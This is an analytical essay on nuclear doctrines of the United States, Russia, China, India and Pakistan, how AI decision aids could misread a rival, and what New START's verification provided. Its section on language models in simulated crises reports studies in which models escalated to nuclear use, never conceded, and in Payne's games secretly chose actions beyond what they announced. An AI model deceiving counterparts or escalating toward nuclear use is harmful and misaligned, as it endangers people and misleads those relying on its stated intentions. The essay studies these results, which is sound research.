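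Launch on warning means firing when sensors detect incoming missiles, before the warheads land. The timetable Blair worked out for the United States allows a president to do this. In its 2022 posture review, the Pentagon said the country kept this ability but did not rely on it. Russia lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack among its conditions for nuclear use.

China's position is the least clear. In the white paper, it says it is improving its early warning, its rapid response and the survivability of its forces. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a posture of "early warning counterstrike", which would amount to launch on warning. A government could regard this as consistent with no first use, because the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons while believing it had kept its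 promise.

### *Sderzhivanie* and reflexive control

The Russian term for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, covers much more than the Western concept, although these comparisons assume that deterrence means the same thing in each country. Western theorists usually follow Thomas Schelling in distinguishing deterrence from compellence, which is forcing someone to act or to stop. They also tend to think that deterrence has failed once a war starts.

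Zatsepina traces Russia's official concept of "strategic deterrence" to the country's 2010 Military Doctrine. It combines military and non-military measures and continues through peace and war. According to the Defence Ministry's encyclopaedia, its purpose is to prevent an adversary from taking military action that would cause Russia damage on a strategic scale. Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a Norwegian scholar, argued in *Russian Strategic Deterrence* (2016) that the concept looks to Westerners like a mixture of deterrence, containment and compellence. Dmitry Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of Russian strategy, attributes the concept to Russia's strategic culture, which has long emphasised pre-emption and controlling escalation.

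This difference could matter in a war. Suppose Russia is fighting a NATO member and destroys a power station with conventional missiles to warn that worse will follow if others join in. A Russian general could call this deterrence, because it is meant to keep the war from growing, while a NATO general would probably call it escalation. Russia's 2024 doctrine fits this wider idea of deterrence, since under it nuclear deterrence continues during a war until someone uses a nuclear weapon.

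The contrast is real, but smaller than a comparison of the two countries' words for deterrence suggests. American officials also plan to deter an enemy from escalating after a war has begun. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes that "escalation management" is an explicit aim in the 2026 National Defense Strategy but was not in the 2018 posture review.

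Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematical psychologist, developed the Soviet idea of reflexive control in the 1960s. It means working out how an opponent sees a situation and then feeding him information that leads him, by his own reasoning, to the decision you want. Timothy Thomas, an American analyst of the Russian military, gives the example of the fake missiles that the Soviet Union paraded through Moscow so that Western governments would overestimate its forces. Adamsky sees reflexive control as part of how Russia practises deterrence today, with nuclear threats among the tools.

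All armies try to deceive, and an outsider can rarely show that a particular Russian statement was designed as reflexive control. The concept can also lead analysts to dismiss both threats and reassurances as manipulation.

Russian leaders gave conflicting signals about nuclear use in autumn 2026. On 1 October Putin said it was essential that nobody ever use weapons of mass destruction, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). On 23 November TASS reported Medvedev's claim that Russia's doctrine "effectively" allows a pre-emptive nuclear strike, although he conceded that it does not directly provide for one. TASS's *Medvedev cites grounds for Russia's preemptive nuclear strike* lists among his grounds a threat to the state's very existence, which is wording from the 2020 doctrine, not the current one. Only the president can order a launch,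 so Putin's words ought to count for more. But Medvedev may be saying what others in Moscow think, or his role may be to frighten Western readers while Putin reassures them.

### Would Russia use a few weapons to end a war?

In the 2018 posture review, the Pentagon said that Russia mistakenly expected limited nuclear first use, or the threat of it, to paralyse NATO and end a war on terms favourable to Russia. Americans call this "escalate to de-escalate". In its strongest version, Russia would seize territory, perhaps in the Baltic states, and then fire one or two small nuclear weapons to deter NATO from retaking it.

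There is evidence for some form of the idea. In 1999 three Russian officers proposed in the General Staff's journal that limited nuclear strikes could end a war. The Defence Ministry discussed the "de-escalation of aggression" in a 2003 paper. The 2020 and 2024 doctrines both include the aim of stopping hostilities on acceptable terms. Russia also says that its president may tell other governments that he is ready to use nuclear weapons, or has decided to. Such a warning could help a leader frighten an enemy into stopping.

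Michael Kofman and Anya Loukianova Fink, two American specialists on the Russian military, criticised the strong version in *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy* (2020). In a large body of Russian military writing, they found a strategy for managing escalation step by step. It began with non-military pressure and conventional strikes, and moved on to nuclear threats, a demonstration and limited use only if those failed. Nuclear use was meant for a large war that Russia was losing or could not otherwise contain, not for keeping conquered land.

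Kofman and Fink think Russia would be willing to use nuclear weapons first in a war with NATO, and that its officers do not believe limited use must lead to all-out war. But they disagree with the Pentagon about when and why Russia would do so. If Russia would use a nuclear weapon only to avoid defeat, NATO can reduce the risk by limiting its own war aims. If Russia would use one to keep its gains, NATO needs to convince Russia that it would keep fighting afterward.

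Ven Bruusgaard argued in *Russian Nuclear Strategy and Conventional Inferiority* (2021) that Russia relied more on nuclear weapons when its conventional forces were weak, and less as they improved. By that reasoning, its heavy losses in Ukraine should have led it to rely more on nuclear weapons again.

Some evidence has appeared since Kofman and Fink wrote. In 2024 the Financial Times reported on leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014, in which officers rehearsed using tactical nuclear weapons fairly early in a major war. One possible criterion for using them was the loss of a fifth of Russia's ballistic missile submarines. The files suggest a lower threshold than the published doctrine of the time, though they are old and training material is not a war plan. Russia also retreated from Kherson in November 2022, weeks after claiming to annex the region, without using a nuclear weapon.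 That counts against the idea that Russia uses nuclear threats and weapons to keep any territory it seizes. But NATO's armies were not fighting there, and the defeat did not endanger the Russian state, so the retreat is weaker evidence about a war with NATO.

### Doubts about China's pledge

A state can easily break a pledge of no first use. Lodgaard describes two situations in which analysts doubt that China would keep its pledge. An enemy might attack China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, so that China had to use those forces or lose them. Or China might face a conventional defeat so severe that it threatened the country's survival.

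The first doubt has some support from Chinese officers. In 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired conventional precision missiles at Chinese territory. He said this was his own opinion, and the government reaffirmed the pledge. The problem he raised has become more serious since then, because China keeps nuclear and conventional versions of some missiles, and an American attack on the conventional ones might hit the nuclear ones.

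The growth of China's arsenal is another reason for doubt. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes the white paper as the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, but finds little in it to explain the build-up. China says in the white paper that openness about intentions is worth more than openness about numbers, which is not very reassuring to a government that doubts China's intentions.

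Defenders of China's no-first-use pledge can point to how it stores its weapons. Lodgaard wrote in 2024 that China kept its warheads in storage in peacetime, separate from the missiles, which a state planning a surprise first strike would not normally do. He attributes the build-up to American offensive and defensive improvements that threatened China's ability to retaliate, and says that a larger arsenal need not mean China has changed its purpose. The main evidence against this view would be warheads kept on missiles every day, especially on the accurate regional ones. Even that would be ambiguous, because a state that feared a disarming strike would also want its missiles ready.

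China's no-first-use pledge probably describes fairly well what its leaders expect to do in most circumstances, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they were losing. American planners cannot rely on it in a war over Taiwan. They would also be wrong to dismiss it, because it affects how China trains its forces and what its officers expect from a conventional war.

### India and Pakistan

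India and Pakistan differ over first use. India declared in 2003 that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, and that its retaliation would be massive, though it kept the option of a nuclear reply to a major biological or chemical attack. Pakistan has never renounced first use. Its conventional forces are weaker than India's, and it has developed a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, to stop Indian armoured columns that cross the border.

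India and Pakistan have had several military crises since their nuclear tests of 1998, including a war at Kargil in 1999 and four days of air, missile and drone strikes in May 2025, but neither has used a nuclear weapon. Opposed doctrines therefore need not lead quickly to nuclear war, even between neighbours who keep fighting.

The same history gives reasons to worry. Pakistani planners have never put much trust in India's no-first-use pledge, and India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in 2019 that its future would depend on circumstances. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued that year that India was acquiring the means for a counterforce strike. The two doctrines also conflict over limited use. Pakistan's short-range missile makes sense if a small nuclear strike can stop a war, but India has promised a massive reply to any nuclear strike, even a small one. Each side has to hope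 that the other would not act on its doctrine. Their crises have been short, and neither army has come close to a situation in which this conflict would matter.

### When is a difference dangerous?

The danger depends on which doctrines states hold and whether they understand each other's, not on whether the doctrines differ. In the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds, the two sides have the same doctrine, because both rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's forces. If China adopted first use and counterforce, the three powers' doctrines would be more alike, but the world would be less safe.

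Lodgaard warns American strategists against mirror-imaging, which in this case means assuming that China reasons as they would in its place. For decades, he writes, China seemed to assume that a nuclear war could not be controlled once it began, and made no plans to fight a limited one. The United States thought it might be possible to stop a nuclear war before it became all-out, and planned accordingly.

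Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American planner would recommend one small nuclear strike on an invasion fleet only if the chance of a large-scale Chinese reply were below 10 per cent. He estimates the chance at 5 per cent by asking what Americans would do in China's place. If Chinese commanders think that no nuclear war can stay small, the true chance might be 50 per cent, and had he known this, he would have advised against the strike. The strike becomes likely because he misjudges how Chinese thinking differs from his own. A planner who understood the difference would be more cautious than one facing a rival who thought like him.

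Even if each side knew where the other expected to stop, they might still try to end the war at different stages and miss the chance to negotiate. After interviewing Chinese experts, Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel warned in 2019 that Chinese confidence that a conventional war would stay conventional could make China bolder in starting one. Lodgaard thinks that if all sides came to agree that a nuclear war could be kept limited, they might become more willing to start one.

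The three countries may be moving towards a shared view that any nuclear use would be grave. After the August preview, Colby denied that he wanted more emphasis on regional weapons and said that crossing the nuclear threshold itself mattered most, according to Calea Europeană's *Pentagon*, a Romanian report. Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Their statement does not settle whether a small nuclear strike counts as a nuclear war.

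One could object that American and Soviet doctrines differed throughout the Cold War without leading to nuclear war. In the 1960s and 1970s many American officials thought that stability came from both sides' ability to destroy each other, while Soviet officers wrote about pre-emption and winning. In 1977 the historian Richard Pipes argued that the Soviet Union believed it could fight and win a nuclear war.

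The Cold War passed without a nuclear war, which is good evidence that the risk was not very high but cannot show that it was negligible. If the chance of nuclear war in any year is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. A 45-year rivalry would avoid nuclear war only about one time in ten if the yearly risk were 5 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time if it were 1 per cent. That record makes a 5 per cent risk unlikely but is quite compatible with a 1 per cent risk, which would still be alarming.

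Cold War crises also show the danger of knowing too little about an adversary. In October 1962 American commanders prepared to invade Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there had nuclear warheads for their short-range weapons. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. A presidential advisory board reviewed the episode in 1990 and called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because he had not known how frightened the Soviet leaders might be.

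## How AI decision aids could misread a rival

In November 1983 Perroots had to judge for himself what the Soviet alert meant. A decision-support system could give an officer in his position an estimate of the other side's intentions. That estimate would depend on someone's assumptions about how the other side thinks about nuclear war, and the officer might not know whose. No such system is publicly known to exist, though parts of it have precedents.

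### From a satellite image to a recommendation

Suppose that during a crisis state A sends its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons and into the forest, because it fears that state B will destroy them. B watches A with a system that works in four steps:

1. Satellites, radars and listening posts collect data.
2. Software classifies the event. It might report that forty launchers have left their garrisons, with 96 per cent confidence.
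3. A model estimates why they left, using assumptions about A's doctrine.
4. The system ranks B's possible responses, and officers take them to a leader who has a few minutes to choose.

The data an AI decision aid relies on may be false. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) reports that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media after Indian strikes on 10 May 2025. Even with perfect data, a state could misjudge its rival's motives.

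Engineers can train the classifier on thousands of pictures of launchers, but they have no examples of a nuclear attack by A. They have to use exercises, war games or A's published doctrine instead, and decide which movements count as preparation for an attack. They will probably label dispersal as a warning sign if B's government believes that A plans to strike first, and as a sign of fear if it believes that A plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate. With a language model nobody has to choose labels, but the books and articles in its training data can have the same effect, and so can its users' instructions. Zatsepina adds that governments keep many past near misses secret, so a model's advice may rest on a very incomplete record without users being told what is missing.

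A mistake about A's intentions is hard to find afterwards. If the classifier has counted trucks as launchers, an analyst can see the error in the picture, but no picture shows what A intends. The estimate reaches B's leader as a single figure, and the people who could question it probably share the assumption behind it.

B's own response can also hide the mistake. If B raises its alert level, A becomes more frightened and disperses more launchers, which B's system counts as further evidence of a planned attack. If the crisis then passes quietly, B's officers may conclude that their alert deterred an attack.

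### Inadvertent, accidental and deliberate escalation

A's dispersal could cause inadvertent escalation, since A did not expect B to see it as a step towards war. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody intended, such as a software fault that sends B's forces an alert order. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain by it. Zatsepina thinks AI could contribute to all three, since a system might also recommend coercion to a leader who is short of time.

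These categories concern only what a government intended. If B fired first because its software put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent, B would have escalated deliberately, but on a false belief. A would see the missiles but have no quick way to tell why B had fired them.

### What an alarm is worth

A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers that do not describe any real system, shows how much an assumption about doctrine can matter. Suppose an alarm detects 99 per cent of attacks and sounds falsely on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and that B puts the chance of an attack today at 1 in 10,000. In ten million days like this there would be 1,000 attacks, and the alarm would catch 990 of them. It would also sound on about 1,000 of the other days, so an alarm would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack.

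Now suppose that B's system treats A as inclined to pre-empt, and so puts the chance of an attack today at 1 in 1,000. Ten million such days would include 10,000 attacks. The alarm would catch 9,900 of them and would still sound falsely about 1,000 times. The same alarm from the same satellites now means about a 91 per cent chance of attack. In general, if $p$ is the chance of an attack before the alarm, $d$ the share of attacks that the alarm detects and $f$ its rate of false alarms, then

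$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

A leader who would wait at 50 per cent might not wait at 91 per cent, and might never learn that the difference came from someone's opinion of A.

B would find the assumption hard to test against experience, because its system would probably raise its estimate only in a crisis. If a crisis lasts ten days, the chance that it ends without an attack is 99 per cent on the higher assumption of 1 in 1,000 a day and 99.9 per cent on the lower one, so B learns almost nothing from a crisis that ends peacefully. If the system used the higher figure every day, the chance of an attack would come to about 31 per cent a year, and a few quiet years would discredit it.

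An independent second sensor would help much more. If B's radars are as accurate as its satellites and detect nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 per cent on the lower assumption and 9 per cent on the higher one. The assumption about doctrine is therefore most harmful when a leader has to decide before the second sensor can report, and Blair's timeline leaves little time for that report.

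### The KGB's computer model

The Soviet Union built something like this without AI. In 1981 its intelligence services began a programme to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". According to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, it was the largest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history.

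As part of this effort, a special KGB unit ran a computer model called VRYAN. PFIAB, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, described it in the secret 1990 review that also assessed Perroots's decision. The KGB wanted the model to "objectively measure the correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak by comparison that a pre-emptive attack might be considered. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's finding that during the war scare the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model", which drew on more than 40,000 weighted elements.

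A low Soviet score meant that the United States was stronger. It was a warning of attack only if one assumed that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union in the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons, which was some evidence against this assumption. But the KGB could not have found its mistake about American intentions by collecting better data for the model, because the data measured only strength.

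*America's greatest intelligence failure?*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that American and Australian intelligence judged that Moscow had strategic superiority at a time when, in the board's view, Soviet leaders thought the balance had turned against them.

The KGB's human reporting had a similar problem. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators of a coming attack, many of which concerned activity around Washington offices, including the White House car park. A car park could be full at night because of a war council or a budget deadline. If each indicator had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any month for an innocent reason, an average of about 15 would appear each month. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later said that KGB stations felt obliged to report alarming information even when they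 did not believe it.

Unredacted (2014), a blog on declassified documents, reports that the KGB received money for 300 new RYaN posts. It also finds hints in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that officers worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" on the subject. But the monthly reports continued until April 1989, well after relations with the United States had improved.

### Did RYaN bring the Soviet Union close to war?

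The board thought the danger had been real. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes the board's conclusion that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". A study published by the CIA (1997) found that the Soviet alarm was closer to genuine fear than to the propaganda that some observers at the time took it for.

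The historian Simon Miles disagrees about Able Archer. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the NATO exercise fairly calmly. The dates of some of the best documents fit his argument. A Stasi (1984) note records that the East German spy chief Markus Wolf learned about a newly developed KGB system for detecting preparations for a first strike in August 1984. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) dates from that November, a year after Able Archer.

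However, Soviet leaders did not need a finished system to be afraid. They may have feared American intentions in general without thinking that this particular exercise was an attack, in which case both the CIA study and Miles could be largely right. American officials argued until 1990 over whether they had understood Soviet fears, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. RYaN is good evidence that a government can turn a fear into a formula and treat the result as objective, but much weaker evidence that doing so nearly caused a war.

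### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

On 26 September 1983, about six weeks before Able Archer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when its system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm, and Petrov reported a malfunction. Nazir and Imtiaz write that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had passed on the alarm. This is probably too strong, because Petrov could not order a launch, and his superiors would have had to believe the alarm even though their ground radars showed nothing.

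Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and could fail. He later explained that he also did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles. This assumption about American doctrine helped him correctly judge the alarm false. If only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms nearly always show only a few, then an alarm that would otherwise mean a 50 per cent chance of attack means about a 1 per cent chance.

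If half of all real attacks would begin with a few missiles, the same alarm would mean about a 33 per cent chance that the attack is real. An officer in Petrov's position would have less reason to dismiss a warning of a small launch if the United States adopted more options for limited nuclear use, as Colby wants.

Petrov's case shows that a warning system needs some assumptions about the rival. Its users need to know what those assumptions are. Petrov could explain his, and a superior could have argued with him. Nazir and Imtiaz contrast this with an official who gets a 94 per cent launch probability from a deep-learning model and cannot reconstruct how the model reached that figure.

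### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

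All five models escalated at the start, and the military strength of the countries they controlled rose throughout, even when nobody had attacked anyone. Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual safety training and chose them in about 7 per cent of its actions. GPT-3.5 once launched a full nuclear attack on a country because that country had acquired nuclear weapons. However, Rivera and colleagues had given some of the countries expansionist aims, so not every arms race in their simulation was a security dilemma.

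Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 only 10 and GPT-4o only 9. The simulated teams also behaved much the same whether their members were supposed to be pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. This is worrying for anyone who wants a model to predict how a particular foreign leader will act.

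#### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more directly whether models can read a rival. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear-armed state against the other two models and against a copy of itself, over 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

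At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

The models predicted each other fairly well until circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them against other models. When it faced defeat at a fixed deadline, it escalated sharply, and it won 75 per cent of those games. In one of them, Gemini predicted a conventional move because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose a large tactical nuclear campaign.

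Claude often went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Payne thinks it was deliberate. GPT-5.2's mistake looks like the mirror-imaging that Lodgaard warns American strategists against.

Payne also built accidents into the games. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and revealed the change only to that model. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Two of them turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, and its rival could not tell that either attack was partly an accident.

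#### The same model in different tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest of these studies, found much less nuclear use. The team asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

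Two of their findings are relevant to hidden assumptions. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

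Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some countries do rely more on nuclear threats. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers on behalf of China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. But the weight a model gives that pledge depends on its training data, and human experts disagree about how seriously to take it.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that language can affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. He gave nine models the last move of a board game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched nearly every time, regardless of language.

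Touchent did not test Russian or Chinese, so his results do not predict what advice Russian or Chinese officers would get from a model. But they suggest that two governments could ask the same software the same question and get different advice.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis against another model | Reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games, but never chose all-out nuclear war |
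| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a nuclear launch is certain to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options for a real nuclear-armed state | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a game has many turns while a question has only one answer. Even so, they suggest that how warlike a model seems depends on the task it is given.

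Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue from this sensitivity that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent, and an instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent.

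Their result is encouraging, but a few words can also have the opposite effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, three of their eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Reducing randomness makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more careful. In the same study, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

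None of these experiments can show how likely a real misreading is. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and he told some models that they were playing risk-tolerant leaders. Decisions in a simulation also have no real consequences. A military system would have its own instructions and secret data, and researchers have not publicly tested one like that. Most importantly, the models in these games usually made the decision themselves, whereas governments say a human would make it.

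### Would leaders trust the software?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rivera and colleagues worry, though they did not test it, that leaders could come to depend on a model's advice and follow it with little thought, which would in effect put the model in charge.

Armed forces have already had fatal accidents of this kind with simpler software. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as a missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

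People can trust machines too little as well as too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The subjects were members of the public, who may behave differently from generals. Petrov knew his system well and doubted it, which fits the pattern, but a president who sees a warning system's output a few times a year is unlikely to know it as well.

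### Could AI make warning better?

Better software might have prevented the false alarm that Petrov faced. Zatsepina reports several such arguments. Vincent Boulanin, for example, suggests that advanced AI could avoid past technical failures in threat detection, and James Black and colleagues think well-designed systems could make leaders less likely to misread an adversary. She replies that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals rarely have.

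Her reply is too sweeping for detection. B does not need A's trust to build software that can tell sunlight from a rocket's exhaust. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, leaders would face one about every 270 years instead of every 27, on the illustrative figures used earlier. An alarm would also mean more when it came:

| Chance of attack today, before the alarm | Chance of attack after an alarm, with 1 false alarm in 10,000 days | Same, with 1 in 100,000 days |
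|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

Proving that the software was this good would be very hard, though. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, a government would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. For 1 day in 100,000, it would need about 820 years. Engineers can test faster by running the software on recorded or simulated data, but those data may leave out conditions the designers did not allow for, such as the unusual alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that caused the 1983 error.

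If officials believed that the software was ten times better than it really was, they would read a 50 per cent chance as 91 per cent. They would make the same error if they wrongly assumed that their rival was inclined to pre-empt.

The case for AI is weaker for judging a rival's intentions. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, whom Zatsepina also cites, propose that AI could help leaders by suggesting a wider range of explanations for an adversary's behaviour. This seems plausible, since human analysts on both sides misread the balance of power in the early 1980s, and a model whose output includes China's no-first-use pledge might help a planner who has stopped thinking about it.

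An AI decision aid could help by listing the possible motives for a rival dispersing its forces and the evidence that would distinguish them. It would be much less useful if it combined the motives into a single probability, but a leader with seven minutes to decide is most likely to ask for that.

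## What nuclear arms control did and what its end removes

Officers can more easily trust an estimate of a rival's intentions if they can check part of it against facts the rival has to disclose. For about fifty years, Washington and Moscow disclosed a good deal to each other under arms control treaties. The last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

The best-known purpose of these treaties was to limit the number of weapons. They also made an uneasy relationship more predictable, according to the *Fact Sheet* of the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts.

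### What a treaty gives besides limits

Jervis's reasoning implies that a state will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival is holding back too. The more it would lose by being wrong, the more confident it has to be. A treaty can raise that confidence and reduce the potential loss.

In a data exchange, each government tells the other how many missiles, launchers and bombers it has and where it keeps them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country's intelligence agencies estimate that a rival has between 1,400 and 2,200 deployed warheads. A cautious planner prepares for 2,200. The rival's planner does the same, and each takes the other's preparations as proof that the high estimate was right. If each side declared 1,550 warheads and the other believed it, both could stop preparing for 650 warheads that may not exist.

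Notifications are messages about particular events, such as a missile test or the transfer of a missile to a repair plant. They help with what Jervis called differentiation, because a missile being moved for repair can look much like one being moved into hiding. They help least in a crisis, when a frightened government will not want to announce where its launchers are going.

Inspections make cheating riskier, so each side can be more confident that the other is honest. They also let a state discover cheating before it has lost much. In the earlier Stag Hunt example, a state that stood to lose 9 by trusting a cheat and to gain 1 by trusting an honest rival had to be 90 per cent confident of its rival's honesty before it held back. If early discovery cut the loss to 3, it would need to be only 75 per cent confident.

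A standing forum lets the two sides argue about doubtful cases in private. Under New START, this was a commission meant to meet at least twice a year. Russia complained there that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently disabled some of its submarine launch tubes. The complaint may have had some substance. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Jeffrey Lewis thinks the navy disabled the tubes in a fairly reversible way.

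The limits themselves affect the offence-defence balance. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each. If Russia aimed two warheads at every silo, it would use 800 warheads to destroy 400. Under a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, that is more than half its deployed force, and American submarines could still retaliate. An attacker with no limit could deploy more warheads, so the same strike would use a smaller share of its force.

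### How New START worked

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in 2010, and the two countries extended it in 2021 for five more years, the only extension it allowed. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) gives the main limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not

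New START limited each country to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed, because a country could quickly put a missile into an empty silo or submarine tube. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more, so the number of available weapons could exceed the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons.

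New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year. Up to ten of these were at bases with deployed weapons, and the rest were at sites such as storage and repair depots. Inspectors flew in at short notice and named the base they would inspect only after landing. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

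Ten visits may sound too few to check hundreds of missiles. But if a share $f$ of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, and the inspectors chose at random, the chance of catching at least one in a year would be

$$1-(1-f)^{10}.$$

If Russia had secretly put two extra warheads on each of 5 per cent of its 700 missiles, it would have had 70 extra warheads, and inspectors would have had a 40 per cent chance of catching an altered missile within a year. At 30 per cent of missiles, it would have had 420 extra warheads, and the chance would have been 97 per cent. Small-scale cheating could have gone unnoticed for a while, but it would have mattered little next to the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed. These estimates are rough because inspectors also spent some of their visits at bomber bases.

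By early 2023 the two countries had carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notifications.

### How the agreements ended

| Date | Event | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 | Limits on defences against long-range missiles |
| August 2019 | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended after the United States withdrew | A ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
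| March 2020 | The pandemic halted New START inspections | Warhead counts on the spot |
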